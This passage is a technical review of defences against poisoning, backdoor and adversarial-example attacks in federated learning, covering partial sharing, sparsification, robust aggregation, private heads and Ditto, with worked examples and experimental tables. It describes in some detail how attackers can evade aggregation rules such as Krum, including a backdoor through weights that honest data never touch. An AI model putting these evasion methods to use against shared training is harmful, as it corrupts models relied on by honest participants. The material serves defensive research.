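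In the 2026 paper, Lari and colleagues acknowledge that partial updates slow learning and that the final error does not necessarily fall by *M*/*D*. They expect a benefit only when the reduction in noise outweighs the slower learning.

Judging from the algorithm, partial sharing might also help because the server doesn't overwrite everything honest clients have learned, so they can correct a poisoned value faster. Suppose a parameter should be 1.0, but an attack has pushed the shared value to 3.0. Under full sharing, every selected client loads 3.0, takes one small step and uploads perhaps 2.95, so the new average is 2.95. Under partial sharing, suppose three of ten clients send this parameter. Two of them haven't loaded the poisoned value and send their own estimate of 1.0, the third sends 2.95, and the other seven count as 3.0. The new average is then about 2.6.

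This works only if each client can estimate the parameters reasonably well from its own data. That is realistic with 50 parameters and 1,000 examples per client, but much less so for a large image network trained on a few hundred photographs.

The reduction in noise also depends on how the server treats missing values. *Thermo-FL* (2026) presents a system for fine-tuning language models on small devices. The number of parameters each device sends depends partly on its temperature, and the system averages each parameter over only the clients that sent it. The paper argues that counting missing values as zero would shrink honest clients' changes and let attackers distort the result by choosing which parameters to send.

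However, this also removes the *M*/*D* reduction. Suppose 30 of 100 clients send each parameter. A malicious client's noise reaches a parameter in only 30% of rounds, but has a weight of 1/30 instead of 1/100 when it does. Its expected energy is therefore 0.3 × (100/30)² ≈ 3.3 times that under full sharing. As with FedCKA's layers, malicious clients could dominate any parameters that few honest clients send. Thermo-FL therefore also discards unusually large or inconsistent updates and limits how much each remaining one can change a parameter.

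### Tests on prediction intervals

Two papers from 2026 tested PSO-Fed in federated conformal prediction, which produces a range of values with a stated chance of containing the right answer. Suppose a model predicts that a material becomes superconducting at 40 kelvin. If 90% of the model's errors on held-out examples are at most 30 kelvin, the 90% interval runs from 10 to 70 kelvin. Intervals built this way contain the true temperature about 90% of the time if new examples resemble the held-out ones. A worse model makes larger errors and needs wider intervals for the same coverage, so the width measures how much poisoning has damaged the model.

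In the federated version, clients send summaries of their errors, which the server uses to set the width. A malicious client can poison the training and then misreport its errors. An earlier method, Rob-FCP, handles false reports by comparing histograms of clients' errors and discarding the outliers, but it assumes that training is safe from attack. Lari and colleagues kept this kind of filter and used PSO-Fed for training.

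The conference paper *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) and its later journal version both simulated 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, that exchanged 15 of 50 parameters. In the conference paper, partial sharing gave intervals 1.8 times tighter than Rob-FCP's. In the journal version, they were only 14% tighter, with a width of 1.76 compared with 2.04 for Rob-FCP.

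The conference paper measured errors with the server's model, while the journal version used each client's own model, which can partly recover from poison between rounds by training on clean data, even under full sharing. This is a more likely reason for the gap between their results than the frequency of attacks, which was slightly higher in the conference paper (malicious clients added noise 25% of the time instead of 20%).

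The journal version also compared partial sharing with robust aggregation under the noise attack. The table gives the trained model's mean squared error, converted from decibels, and the interval widths.

| Aggregation rule | Parameters sent | Mean squared error | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 100% | 0.104 | 2.04 |
| Plain average | 20% | 0.044 | 1.62 |
| Krum | 100% | 0.015 | 0.77 |
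| Multi-Krum | 100% | 0.0089 | 0.58 |
| Median | 100% | 0.0045 | 0.44 |
| Median | 20% | 0.0041 | 0.50 |

Partial sharing reduced the error by 58%, while the median with full sharing reduced it by 96%. Combining the two gave about the same error as the median alone and slightly wider intervals, but exchanged 80% fewer parameters. Lari and colleagues therefore describe partial sharing as a complement to robust aggregation, not a replacement.

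The benefit depended on the attack. In ALIE ("a little is enough"), attackers keep their changes within the normal variation of honest updates. Against this attack, sending 20% of parameters did worse than full sharing with a plain average, with an error of 0.013 instead of 0.010 and intervals 16% wider. ALIE had done little damage to plain averaging, so the slower learning probably hurt performance more than weakening the attack helped. Lari and colleagues say that full sharing may be preferable in this case if bandwidth isn't a concern.

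When 40 of the 100 clients reversed and slightly amplified their updates, training diverged under full sharing with a plain average but stayed stable when clients sent 20% of the parameters. The error with partial sharing was 0.017, almost as low as the 0.016 for full sharing with a median. This is the strongest result for partial sharing because the attack isn't just random noise, though Lari and colleagues don't claim a general guarantee against it.

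The other tests used real data. In one, which predicted the temperature at which materials become superconducting, sending a quarter of the parameters narrowed the intervals from 74.3 to 64.1 kelvin under the noise attack. The clients' data overlapped in this test, because 100 clients each received 3,000 examples from a set of 21,263.

Lari and colleagues also trained a neural network with 210,945 parameters to predict when songs came out. Two of the ten clients were malicious. The network's prediction intervals were 26.1 years wide without an attack and 28.9 years wide under the noise attack when clients shared all parameters. Sharing only 30% of the parameters reduced the width under attack to 27.6 years, undoing almost half the damage. However, the widths had a standard deviation of three to four years across the five runs, so this is weak evidence that sharing less helps neural networks.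 Under ALIE, there was almost no difference between sharing half the parameters and sharing all of them.

None of these experiments tested backdoors. A backdoor attacker pushes the model in the same direction every round. If clients share a new random subset of parameters each round, the attacker eventually gets to send every parameter.

### Sending only the largest changes

Many systems save bandwidth by top-*k* sparsification, in which each client sends only its *k* largest values and their positions. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparsification Under Siege* that this helps attackers evade detection.

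Suppose two honest clients have almost identical changes, (0.51, 0.49, 0.50, 0.48) and (0.49, 0.51, 0.48, 0.50), and each sends only its two largest. The first sends parameters one and three, and the second sends two and four. If the server counts missing values as zero, the squared distance between them rises from 0.0016 to 1.02. The distance between two attackers that agree to send the same values for the same parameters is zero. A rule such as Krum, which favors updates that are close together, may then select an attacker's update.

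Jin and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Eight of the 20 clients were malicious, and clients sent half of the parameters. The attacks were all untargeted and began in round ten. Existing defenses worked only in some cases. Multi-Krum withstood scaled-up updates on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but failed on CIFAR-100 against random noise and against updates designed to oppose the direction of honest updates. With the trimmed mean, the model withstood flipped labels on CIFAR-10, but lost much of its accuracy under the opposing and scaled-up updates.

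These failures are only partly evidence against sparsification. The trimmed mean removed the top and bottom 10% of values, too few to exclude attackers who make up 40% of clients, even under full sharing. Jin and colleagues also tested the defenses only with sparse updates, so the results don't show how well the same defenses would have worked with complete ones.

Their own defense, FLARE, has two steps. The server first checks which parameters each client chose to send. Honest clients' choices overlapped considerably even when their data differed, so the server excludes clients with unusually little overlap. It measures overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of parameters that both clients sent divided by the number that at least one of them sent.

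The second step compares the directions in which clients changed the parameters they have in common, that is, whether they raised or lowered each one. In the experiments, these directions matched much more among malicious clients than among honest ones, so the server groups clients by how well their directions match and removes the tight groups. Krum would instead favor updates that agree this closely.

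FLARE kept accuracy high and stable against all four attacks, and on CIFAR-100 it did so with 20%, 30% and 40% of clients malicious. But with the default settings and 20 clients, the server only recognizes groups of at least four. Fewer attackers, or attackers that deliberately varied their updates, might escape the second step. Jin and colleagues tested sending between 40% and 60% of parameters and warn that detection may become unstable below that range, where sparsification saves the most bandwidth.

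### Using important parameters to find poison

The server can instead choose which parameters to update. In *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021), clients limit the length of their updates, the server combines them, and only the largest values of the combined update change the model. Suppose nine of ten clients raise parameter A by 0.2, and one attacker raises parameter B by 1.0. The averages are 0.18 and 0.10, so if the server keeps one value, it keeps A. An attacker can no longer change a parameter just by choosing to send it. The method also lowers accuracy. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, lists a drop from 90.0% to 87.0% on CIFAR-10 without an attack.

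Han, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis*, use the importance of parameters to identify poisoned models. In their method, FedCPA, clients send everything, and the server scores each parameter by multiplying its value θ by its change Δ during local training:

$$p = |\Delta \cdot \theta|$$

A parameter of 2.0 that changes by 0.1 scores 0.2 (2.0 × 0.1), while one of 0.01 that changes by 0.5 scores only 0.005. Han and colleagues found that honest clients largely agree on which parameters are most and least important, even when their data differ. Most changes in rank occur in the middle. Poisoning changes the ranking at both ends, perhaps because an attacker has to alter parameters that matter for predictions and also uses ones that were previously unused.

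The server compares every pair of models by how much their top and bottom sets overlap and how similarly they rank the parameters they have in common. Models that resemble the others less get less weight in the average. This reduced the backdoor success rate from 51.4% to 21.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 74.6% to 43.2% on TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, where the remaining rate is still a serious problem. The reductions are about 2.3-fold and 1.7-fold, not threefold and twofold as Han and colleagues describe them.

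FedCPA would be hard to combine with top-*k* sparsification. Clients that send only their largest values leave out most of the least important parameters, which are one of the two sets the server needs to compare.

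## Does robust aggregation work better on shared features than on whole models?

When clients keep their heads private, the server still has to combine their extractors, and it can use Krum, the median or the trimmed mean instead of a plain average. These rules work best when honest clients send similar updates, and private heads can make the updates more similar by absorbing much of what is particular to each client. A proof from 2026 shows that this can remove a limit on robust aggregation that applies to whole models. However, the proof relies on strict assumptions and has little bearing on backdoors.

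### Unusual honest clients look like attackers

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, point out that when one client's update is very different from all the others, the server cannot tell whether the client is malicious or is honest but has unusual data. The server should ignore a malicious update, but an update from the only hospital that treats a rare disease is especially valuable.

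Robust rules can therefore fail even without attackers. If six honest clients send an update of +1 for a parameter and five send −1, the average is 0.09. But the median and Krum's choice are both +1, which ignores almost half the clients.

Karimireddy and colleagues saw the same problem on MNIST. In one test, no client was malicious, but clients held different digits and some digits were much rarer than others. In another, the digits were equally common, and five malicious clients out of 25 copied one honest client's update. This "mimic" attack gives that client's data too much weight, and the server can't filter out the copies because they are identical to an honest update. The table gives accuracy in percent.

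| Aggregation rule | Rare digits, no attack | Same, with bucketing | Mimic attack | Same, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Centered clipping shortens updates that lie far from an estimate of the average, then averages them all. This method did nearly as well as plain averaging, probably because it never discards a client completely.

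Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server averages random pairs of updates before it applies the aggregation rule. If a pair contains a +1 and a −1, they cancel, so the averages differ less than the individual updates do. But one malicious update corrupts the average of its pair, which can double the malicious share of the rule's inputs.

### How far a robust rule can miss the honest average

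Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a definition that covers Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and several other rules. Suppose *n* clients send updates *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ, and *f* of the clients may be malicious, with *f* < *n*/2. An aggregation rule *F* is (*f*, κ)-robust if every group *H* of *n* − *f* clients satisfies

$$\left\|F(u_1,\dots,u_n)-\bar u_H\right\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}\left\|u_i-\bar u_H\right\|^2$$

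where *ū*_H is the group's average update. The inequality has to hold for every such group because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. When *H* is the honest group, the left side is the squared error of the rule. The right side is κ times the honest clients' disagreement, measured as their average squared distance from their own average.

For example, suppose there are twelve clients, two of them malicious, and κ = 0.25. Five honest clients send +1 and five send −1. Their average is 0 and each update is 1 away from it, so the bound allows a squared error of up to 0.25, or an error of up to 0.5. More data doesn't help if the clients really need opposite changes, since each client would only measure its own +1 or −1 more precisely. But if all ten honest clients send +1, the bound is zero, and the rule has to return +1 whatever the other two send.

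With two malicious clients out of twelve, no rule can have a κ below 0.25. Suppose ten clients send 0 and two send 1. If the two that sent 1 are malicious, the honest clients all agree, so the rule must return 0. But those two could be honest clients with unusual data, and two of the clients that sent 0 could be malicious. The rule receives the same values in both cases, so it still returns 0. The honest average is now 0.2 and the disagreement is 0.16, so the squared error is 0.04, or 0.25 times the disagreement. Allouah and colleagues show that, in general, κ is never below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*) when *f* of *n* clients are malicious.

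The trimmed mean comes close to this limit when few clients are malicious. For Krum and the median, κ stays around 1 or higher even with very few malicious clients. Nearest-neighbor mixing brings κ down to the order of *f*/*n* for these rules. The server first replaces each update with the average of the *n* − *f* updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies the rule.

The allowed error also limits how close the finished model can get to an optimum, where the gradient of the honest clients' average loss is zero. Allouah and colleagues prove that if the honest clients' disagreement never exceeds *G*², the square of this gradient falls to at most 4κ*G*² plus a term that shrinks with more rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid an error of order (*f*/*n*)*G*², however long it trains.

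*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) analyzes regression with one shared model. As clients get more data, the errors due to noisy labels and small samples shrink, but an error remains that is κ times the differences between the models that best fit each honest client.

Heterogeneity can also reduce the share of malicious clients that training can withstand. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) allows the disagreement among clients' gradients to grow by *B*² times the squared average gradient. The largest tolerable share is then 1/(2 + *B*²), or one third when *B* = 1.

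### Private heads can make honest updates agree

To see how private heads help, suppose each input has two independent numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, with mean zero and variance one. Half the clients (type A) have labels 2*x*₁, and the other half (type B) have labels −*x*₁. If they all share one model that multiplies *x*₁ by a weight, the best weight is 0.5. At that weight, the gradient of the squared error is −3 for type A and +3 for type B. With κ = 0.25, the aggregation error can therefore be as large as 1.5, however long the clients train.

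Now suppose they share an extractor that computes one feature, *x*₁ + *bx*₂, and each client multiplies it by a private head. The right value of *b* is 0 for both. After each client has fitted its best head for the current *b*, the gradients for *b* are:

| Current *b* | Client A's gradient | Client B's gradient | Largest error if κ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.56 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
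| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The clients need opposite predictions, but both benefit from reducing *b*. As the extractor improves, their disagreement disappears, and so does the attackers' influence.

Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, prove a general version of this for nonlinear extractors. They assume that client *i*'s labels come from

$$Y = \mathbf{h}_i^*\,\phi_{\mathbf{B}^*}(X) + \text{noise}$$

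where φ is the extractor, **B**\* holds its true parameters and **h**ᵢ\* is client *i*'s true linear head. Each round goes as follows:

1. The server sends the current extractor to the clients.
2. Each honest client draws two fresh batches of *m* examples. It fits its head exactly on the first batch while keeping the extractor fixed.
3. It computes the extractor's gradient on the second batch and mixes it with its earlier gradients, which reduces noise.
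4. It sends this mixture to the server. Malicious clients send whatever they like.
5. The server combines what it receives with an (*f*, κ)-robust rule and takes one step.

This is close to FedRep, except that clients send gradients instead of trained extractors and the server uses a robust rule.

The central lemma bounds how much the honest clients' extractor gradients disagree, averaged over all rounds. The bound has four parts: the extractor's initial error divided by the number of rounds, errors due to limited data, random noise in the gradients, and the size of the honest clients' average gradient. It has no term like *G*² for a fixed difference between clients, which would persist even with unlimited data and training.

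The main theorem then bounds the squared length of the honest clients' average extractor gradient over *T* rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$\frac{\Delta_0}{\sqrt T} \;+\; \kappa\left(\frac{d_{\text{rep}}}{m\,(n-f)}+\frac{d_{\text{head}}}{m}\right)\sigma^2 \;+\; \left(\kappa+\kappa^2+\frac{1+\kappa}{n-f}\right)\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sqrt T}$$

The first term comes from a bad starting point and fades with more rounds. The second comes from limited data; σ² is the label noise, and the two *d*'s measure how many parameters the clients have to learn. Honest clients pool their data to learn the extractor, so the extractor's part of this term is divided by the number of honest clients, but each client fits its head alone. The third term comes from gradient noise, σ_g², and also fades with more rounds. Attackers enlarge the last two terms through κ but can't stop either from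 shrinking.

Toso and colleagues extend the result to classifiers trained with squared error. They assume that the most likely class is always at least γ more probable than the next. The model then disagrees with the best possible classifier on at most a fraction 2*E*/γ² of examples, where *E* is the average squared error in the predicted probabilities. If *E* is 0.01 and γ is 0.5, this limit is 8%.

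### Earlier proofs needed a perfect fit

Karimireddy and colleagues had already found one way around the limit. If a single model is large enough to fit every honest client's data perfectly, all honest gradients are zero at the solution. They no longer differ there, so training can reach the exact optimum if few enough clients are malicious. No single model can fit everyone's data perfectly if two people rate the same photograph differently, but a shared model with a private head for each client can.

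*Partially Personalized Federated Learning* (Mishchenko, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2023) proves that partial sharing can withstand a small fraction of malicious clients even when data are heterogeneous. The proof assumes that some shared part lets every client fit its data perfectly once the client has tuned its private part, and that gradient noise disappears at the solution. Toso and colleagues allow noisy labels and show how the error depends on the amount of data.

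Mishchenko and colleagues point out that a suitable division of the model always exists, because clients could keep every parameter private, but then they would no longer be cooperating. A larger private part makes it easier for clients to agree on the shared part, while a smaller one is easier to train on each client's data. They leave the choice of size to future work.

*Byzantine Resilient Federated Multi-Task Representation Learning* (Le and Moothedath, 2025) introduced a similar system before the 2026 proof. Clients share all layers except the last, and the server combines the shared layers with Krum or the geometric median.

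### Tests on images and exam scores

Toso and colleagues compared private heads with one fully shared model. In both cases the server used nearest-neighbor mixing followed by either Krum or the trimmed mean. They tested the mimic attack and a version of ALIE in which, for each parameter, attackers send the honest clients' average plus 1.5 standard deviations.

For CIFAR-10, each of 100 clients had 500 training images from two classes. FEMNIST was again divided by writer. Every round combined 50 honest and five malicious updates. The table gives percent accuracy on honest clients' test data with Krum and the usual cross-entropy loss. Results with the trimmed mean were within one percentage point of these.

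| Dataset and attack | One shared model | Private heads |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mimic | 46.4 | 88.5 |
| FEMNIST, ALIE | 73.0 | 91.9 |
| FEMNIST, mimic | 70.3 | 92.4 |

Across both attacks and both rules, private heads gained 38 to 42 points on CIFAR-10 and 19 to 22 on FEMNIST.

The CIFAR-10 gain is weak evidence about robustness. Each client has only two classes, so it could get about 50% accuracy by guessing between them, which is better than the shared model did. A private head learns which two classes its client has, which would help even without attackers. Toso and colleagues did not test clients that train alone, which no attacker can affect. On the same split of CIFAR-10, Collins and colleagues measured 89.8% accuracy for such clients, slightly more than private heads reached in Toso and colleagues' experiment.

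The FEMNIST results are more convincing. Without attackers, Pillutla and colleagues found that private output layers improved accuracy on handwritten characters by only 0.4 points. Personalization alone therefore probably doesn't explain a gain of about 20 points, although their network was different and had already been trained with all parameters shared. Toso and colleagues also reduced the number of honest updates per round while keeping five malicious ones. With ten honest updates, making a third of the total malicious, accuracy with private heads stayed near 90% under the mimic attack, while the shared model did much worse.

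The third test was to predict exam scores at 139 London schools, with 20 honest and five malicious updates per round. Private heads reduced the mean squared error from 0.76 to 0.63 under ALIE. Under the mimic attack, the error fell only from 0.65 to 0.63, about as much as it varied between runs. Using each school's average score as the prediction gave an error of 0.88.

The mimic attack in these tests was probably weaker than the original. Karimireddy and colleagues had the attackers copy the same client throughout, so that its influence built up. In these tests, the attackers copied whichever honest client the server sampled first, which would usually change from round to round.

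### The assumptions are strict

The most important assumption is that one extractor suits every honest client. Suppose client A's labels are 2*x*₁ as before, but client B's are 2*x*₂. The feature *x*₁ + *bx*₂ fits A best when *b* is zero, and fits B better as *b* grows. At *b* = 1, their gradients are +2 and −2 even with perfect heads, so the disagreement is again permanent. Hospitals with very different scanners could be in this position. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (2023) warns that a common representation is not always realistic when there are many tasks, and that reusing one in a different context can do harm. According to *Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination* (2025), researchers have paid little attention to learning a shared representation when some tasks are contaminated and don't fit it.

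The proof also assumes that each client finds the best possible head in every round. If a head is only partly trained, the extractor is also updated to correct the head's errors, which can differ between clients. Toso and colleagues leave this case to future work. Incomplete training may not matter much for small heads. In a linear problem without attackers, Mishchenko and colleagues needed ten steps of a standard solver per round to reduce the error to 0.0001, and 30 to converge to the exact solution.

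The bound is useful only when clients have a lot of data. The proof assumes they get fresh examples in every round, whereas real clients reuse the same ones. Toso and colleagues define *d*_head as the number of parameters in the head or in the extractor, whichever is larger. Their CIFAR-10 extractor has more than 300,000 parameters and each client has 500 training images, so *d*_head/*m* is above 600. The theorem describes how errors shrink, but it doesn't give a meaningful limit on them for a network of this size.

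The theorem requires that fewer than half the clients be malicious and that κ be below a threshold that depends on the network and the data. With five attackers among 55 clients, κ can be no lower than 0.11. With 25 attackers, it can be no lower than 5, which may well be above the threshold. Toso and colleagues don't know whether this restriction on κ is necessary. In their analysis of a single shared regression model, enough data per client made a similar restriction unnecessary.

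The theorem also requires that training start near the true extractor and that any change to the extractor's parameters change the honest clients' predictions. The networks in the experiments don't meet the second condition, because doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit and halving those out of it leaves every prediction unchanged. So the theorem doesn't strictly cover these networks, and the experiments support the general idea more than the proof.

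### A backdoor can survive convergence

The theorem holds whatever malicious clients send, including updates designed to get past the aggregation rule. But it measures the damage only on honest clients' data, which contain no triggers. A model can fit those data perfectly and still give the attacker's label to every image with a trigger.

Suppose one corner pixel is black (zero) in every honest image, and the trigger turns it white. The first-layer weights for this pixel never affect an honest prediction, so their honest gradients are always zero. If an attacker changes these weights slightly in each round, no honest client changes them back. Krum may let the changes through because it accepts or rejects whole updates, and ordinary noise in the other weights can hide a small difference in these. The trimmed mean would block the changes if it removed enough values, since all the honest values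 are exactly zero. But with nearest-neighbor mixing, the server may average the malicious values into the honest ones before trimming.

Toso and colleagues also prove that the extractor's parameters approach the true ones, which would leave little room for a backdoor. But that result requires every change to the parameters to affect honest predictions, and the weights from the black pixel violate this condition too.

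Neither attack in their experiments was a backdoor. Karimireddy and colleagues say they study overall accuracy and describe defending against backdoors on heterogeneous data as an open problem. The backdoor attacks PFedBA and Bad-PFL got past Multi-Krum even when heads were private.

### Relying less on other clients

A client can also protect itself by limiting how much it uses the shared model. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, do this with the penalty that ties each client's complete private model *v*ₖ to the shared model *w*. Client *k* minimizes

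$$F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|v_k-w\|^2$$

where *F*ₖ is the loss on its own data. With λ = 0 the client learns alone, and with a very large λ it copies the shared model. A smaller λ gives protection if attackers have corrupted the shared model, but the client then benefits less from other clients' data.

Li and colleagues work out the best λ for a simple problem in which each client estimates one number from *m* noisy measurements:

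$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\cdot\frac{n}{n\rho^2+\frac{f}{n-1}\left(\rho_a^2-\rho^2\right)}$$

σ² is the variance of the noise, ρ² is the variance of the true numbers across honest clients, and ρₐ² is the larger variance across malicious ones. With ten clients and σ²/*m* = ρ² = 0.1, the best λ is 1 if nobody is malicious, so a client gives its own estimate and the shared one equal weight. If three clients are malicious and ρₐ² = 9.1, the best λ falls to 0.25, so a client gives its own estimate 80% of the weight. This attack is fairly mild because the malicious clients' numbers scatter around the same center as everyone else's, whereas real attackers could all push in one direction.

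The table gives accuracy on FEMNIST, in percent, under three untargeted attacks.

| Attack | Malicious clients | One shared model | Training alone | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 80.4 | 62.8 | 83.4 |
| Wrong labels | 50% | 72.7 | 62.7 | 76.2 |
| Wrong labels | 80% | 57.4 | 60.7 | 67.2 |
| Random updates | 50% | 70.3 | 62.7 | 70.0 |
| Scaled-up updates | 20% | 31.4 | 62.0 | 61.3 |

Ditto was still useful when 80% of clients had wrong labels, a setting in which (*f*, κ)-robustness is impossible. Under the scaled-up updates, it did about as well as training alone, so cooperation no longer helped but did little harm. These results may be slightly optimistic, because Li and colleagues assumed that clients could tell whether an attack was strong and restricted λ accordingly.

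Ditto also works with robust aggregation. When 10% of clients sent scaled-up updates, clipping the updates on the server raised Ditto's accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3%. When 20% of clients were malicious, Ditto with clipping reached 67.2%, compared with 6.1% for a shared model with clipping. Li and colleagues left backdoor attacks to future work, and Ditto did not stop backdoors in Qin and colleagues' tests.

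Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, calculated how much weight a client should give to a robust average of everyone's estimates. In one of their settings, 600 clients each have 20 measurements with a standard deviation of 15, and the clients' true values differ with a standard deviation of 2. According to their formula, the robust average should get about 74% of the weight if no client is malicious, and 59% if 100 are malicious and κ has its lowest possible value of 0.25. If each client had 2,000 measurements, with the same 100 malicious clients, the weight would be only 2%, because clients could estimate their own values accurately from their own data. They conclude that clients with simple tasks often do better alone when some of the others are malicious. The CIFAR-10 clients with two classes each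 seem to be an example.

Clients can also choose whom to learn from. *Selective Collaboration for Robust Federated Learning* (Tupitsa, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) weights each client's update by how useful it is for a target task. An earlier version, *Federated Learning Can Find Friends That Are Advantageous* (2024), sets these weights by minimizing the loss on validation data, and in its experiments the method withstood a malicious majority. Like FLTrust, the method needs clean data that represent the task well.

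## Does the choice of shared parts protect against adversarial examples?

A client can behave honestly during training and then use its copy of the model to make adversarial examples against other clients. Robust aggregation does not prevent this. In experiments, keeping parts of the model private gave little protection unless clients also trained on adversarial examples, even though such examples work less well on models that differ from the attacker's.

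### Examples made on one model often fool another

Suppose three clients each have a spam filter that computes a score from two numbers describing a message, and a positive score means spam. One client is a spammer whose message is (0.5, 0.3). To get the message past the spammer's own filter, the spammer lowers the first number, which has a positive weight, by 0.05 and raises the second, which has a negative weight, by 0.05.

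| Filter | Weights | Score of original message | Score of altered message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer | (2, −3) | 0.1 | −0.15 |
| Client A | (1.5, −2) | 0.15 | −0.025 |
| Client B | (1, 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The altered message also gets past client A's filter, which the spammer has never seen, because that filter's weights have the same signs. The two changes cancel out in client B's filter.

A private head may help less than this example implies. The attacker knows the shared extractor exactly, so it can search for a small change to a horse photograph that makes the extractor produce the features of a truck. Any head that recognizes trucks will then classify the photograph as a truck. Poisoned features have the same effect, but this attack requires no poisoning.

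In *pFedDef*, Kim, Singh and colleagues (2022) measured how well adversarial examples transfer between clients. They compared full sharing, separate training and FedEM, in which each client mixes several shared models (three here). Each cell below gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy against another client's adversarial examples, in percent.

| Dataset | Training alone | FedEM | Full sharing |
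|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52, 38 | 84, 10 | 81, 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 29, 4 | 34, 3 | 31, 1 |
| CelebA (celebrity photographs) | 57, 19 | 85, 13 | 80, 1 |
| MovieLens (film ratings) | 59, 12 | 64, 10 | 51, 0 |

FedEM had the best clean accuracy on every dataset. Its robust accuracy was between those of the other two methods but never above 13%, so personalization alone gave clients almost no protection against adversarial examples.

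FedEM keeps only the mixing proportions private, so it also isn't partial sharing in the usual sense. Kim and colleagues ran one small test with private layers, using handwritten characters, eight clients and a five-layer network. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label succeeded 82% of the time when clients shared two layers and kept three private, 94% when they shared three, and 90% when they shared four.

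Clean accuracy in that test fell from 82% to 71% and then 43% as clients shared more layers. The 43% figure is suspiciously low, since fully shared models do much better on handwritten characters in other studies. Something probably went wrong in training, so the attack rates are hard to interpret. The test also had no fully shared or separately trained models for comparison.

To explain transfer, Kim and colleagues measured how far an input must move in a fixed direction before each of two models changes its answer, and took the difference as the distance between their decision boundaries. In the direction of an adversarial example, this distance averaged 49.7 on CIFAR-10 for clients that trained alone, 10.0 for FedEM and zero for full sharing, which matches the order of their robust accuracy. On CelebA, it was larger for FedEM (12.8) than for clients that trained alone (8.6), yet FedEM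 was less robust, so this distance is only part of the explanation.

### Clients with similar data are easier to attack

In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trace the transferability of adversarial examples back to the clients' data. They chose to study transfer attacks because these seem more practical than poisoning. A transfer attack needs only one attacker, however many clients there are, and a former client that kept its model could carry it out.

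Their analysis uses FedProx, a version of full sharing in which a penalty of strength μ keeps each client's model close to the shared one during local training. The argument has three steps:

1. If two models have similar parameters, an adversarial example causes a similar loss on both. Xiong and colleagues assume that the difference in loss is at most ι times the distance between the models.
2. The attacker and the victim start each round from the same shared model, so this distance is initially zero.
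3. Each training step can add to the distance in proportion to *D*, the difference between the clients' class shares. It also multiplies the existing distance by at most *b* = 1 − ημ + ηγ, where η is the step size and γ limits how fast gradients change.

If no gradient is longer than *G*, the losses after *m* local steps satisfy

$$|\ell_{\text{attacker}}-\ell_{\text{victim}}| \;\le\; \iota\,\eta\,G\,D\,\left(1+b+b^2+\dots+b^{m-1}\right)$$

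This follows the proof, which multiplies two terms that the printed theorem adds. If 80% of the attacker's images are trucks and 20% are horses, *D* is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for a victim with the opposite proportions. For a victim with 60% trucks and 40% horses, *D* is 0.4. With the same constants, the limit is then a third as large, and the attacker can be more confident that its examples will work. A stronger penalty μ has the same effect because it lowers *b*, so a technique that stabilizes training on uneven data may also help attackers.

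The formula gives an upper limit on the difference between the two losses. It doesn't show that adversarial examples fail when the data differ, because the actual difference in loss may be far below that limit. It also assumes that each class, such as trucks, looks alike on every client, which isn't true of images from hospitals with different scanners.

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Xiong and colleagues found that the difference in class shares correlated moderately with the difference in loss (rank correlations above 0.4 and 0.5). But uneven data hardly protected clients, since robust accuracy without a defense was below 1% under all four attacks, for both network types, with even and uneven data alike.

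### Adversarial training is harder when clients differ

The main defense is to train on adversarial examples. If *w* is the model and δ is a change no larger than ε, adversarial training solves

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(w,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training has an inner part, which finds the change to each input that most increases the loss, and an outer part, which adjusts the model to do well despite that change. *SAFE* (2026), which presents a system for brain-computer interfaces, describes the usual federated version, in which clients make adversarial examples from their own data, train on them and send their models to the server for averaging.

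Generating examples for adversarial training takes a lot of computation because a typical attack uses seven or more small steps, each of which needs a gradient. According to *Federated Robustness Propagation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2021), adversarial training can take three to ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Clients with little computing power can use a single large step instead, but they then train on weaker examples.

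Uneven data make adversarial training harder. It needs a lot of data, and each client has little. Hong and colleagues add that adversarial changes to images shift the features inside a network. If only some clients train on adversarial examples, even two clients with the same kind of images can have heads that work on different features.

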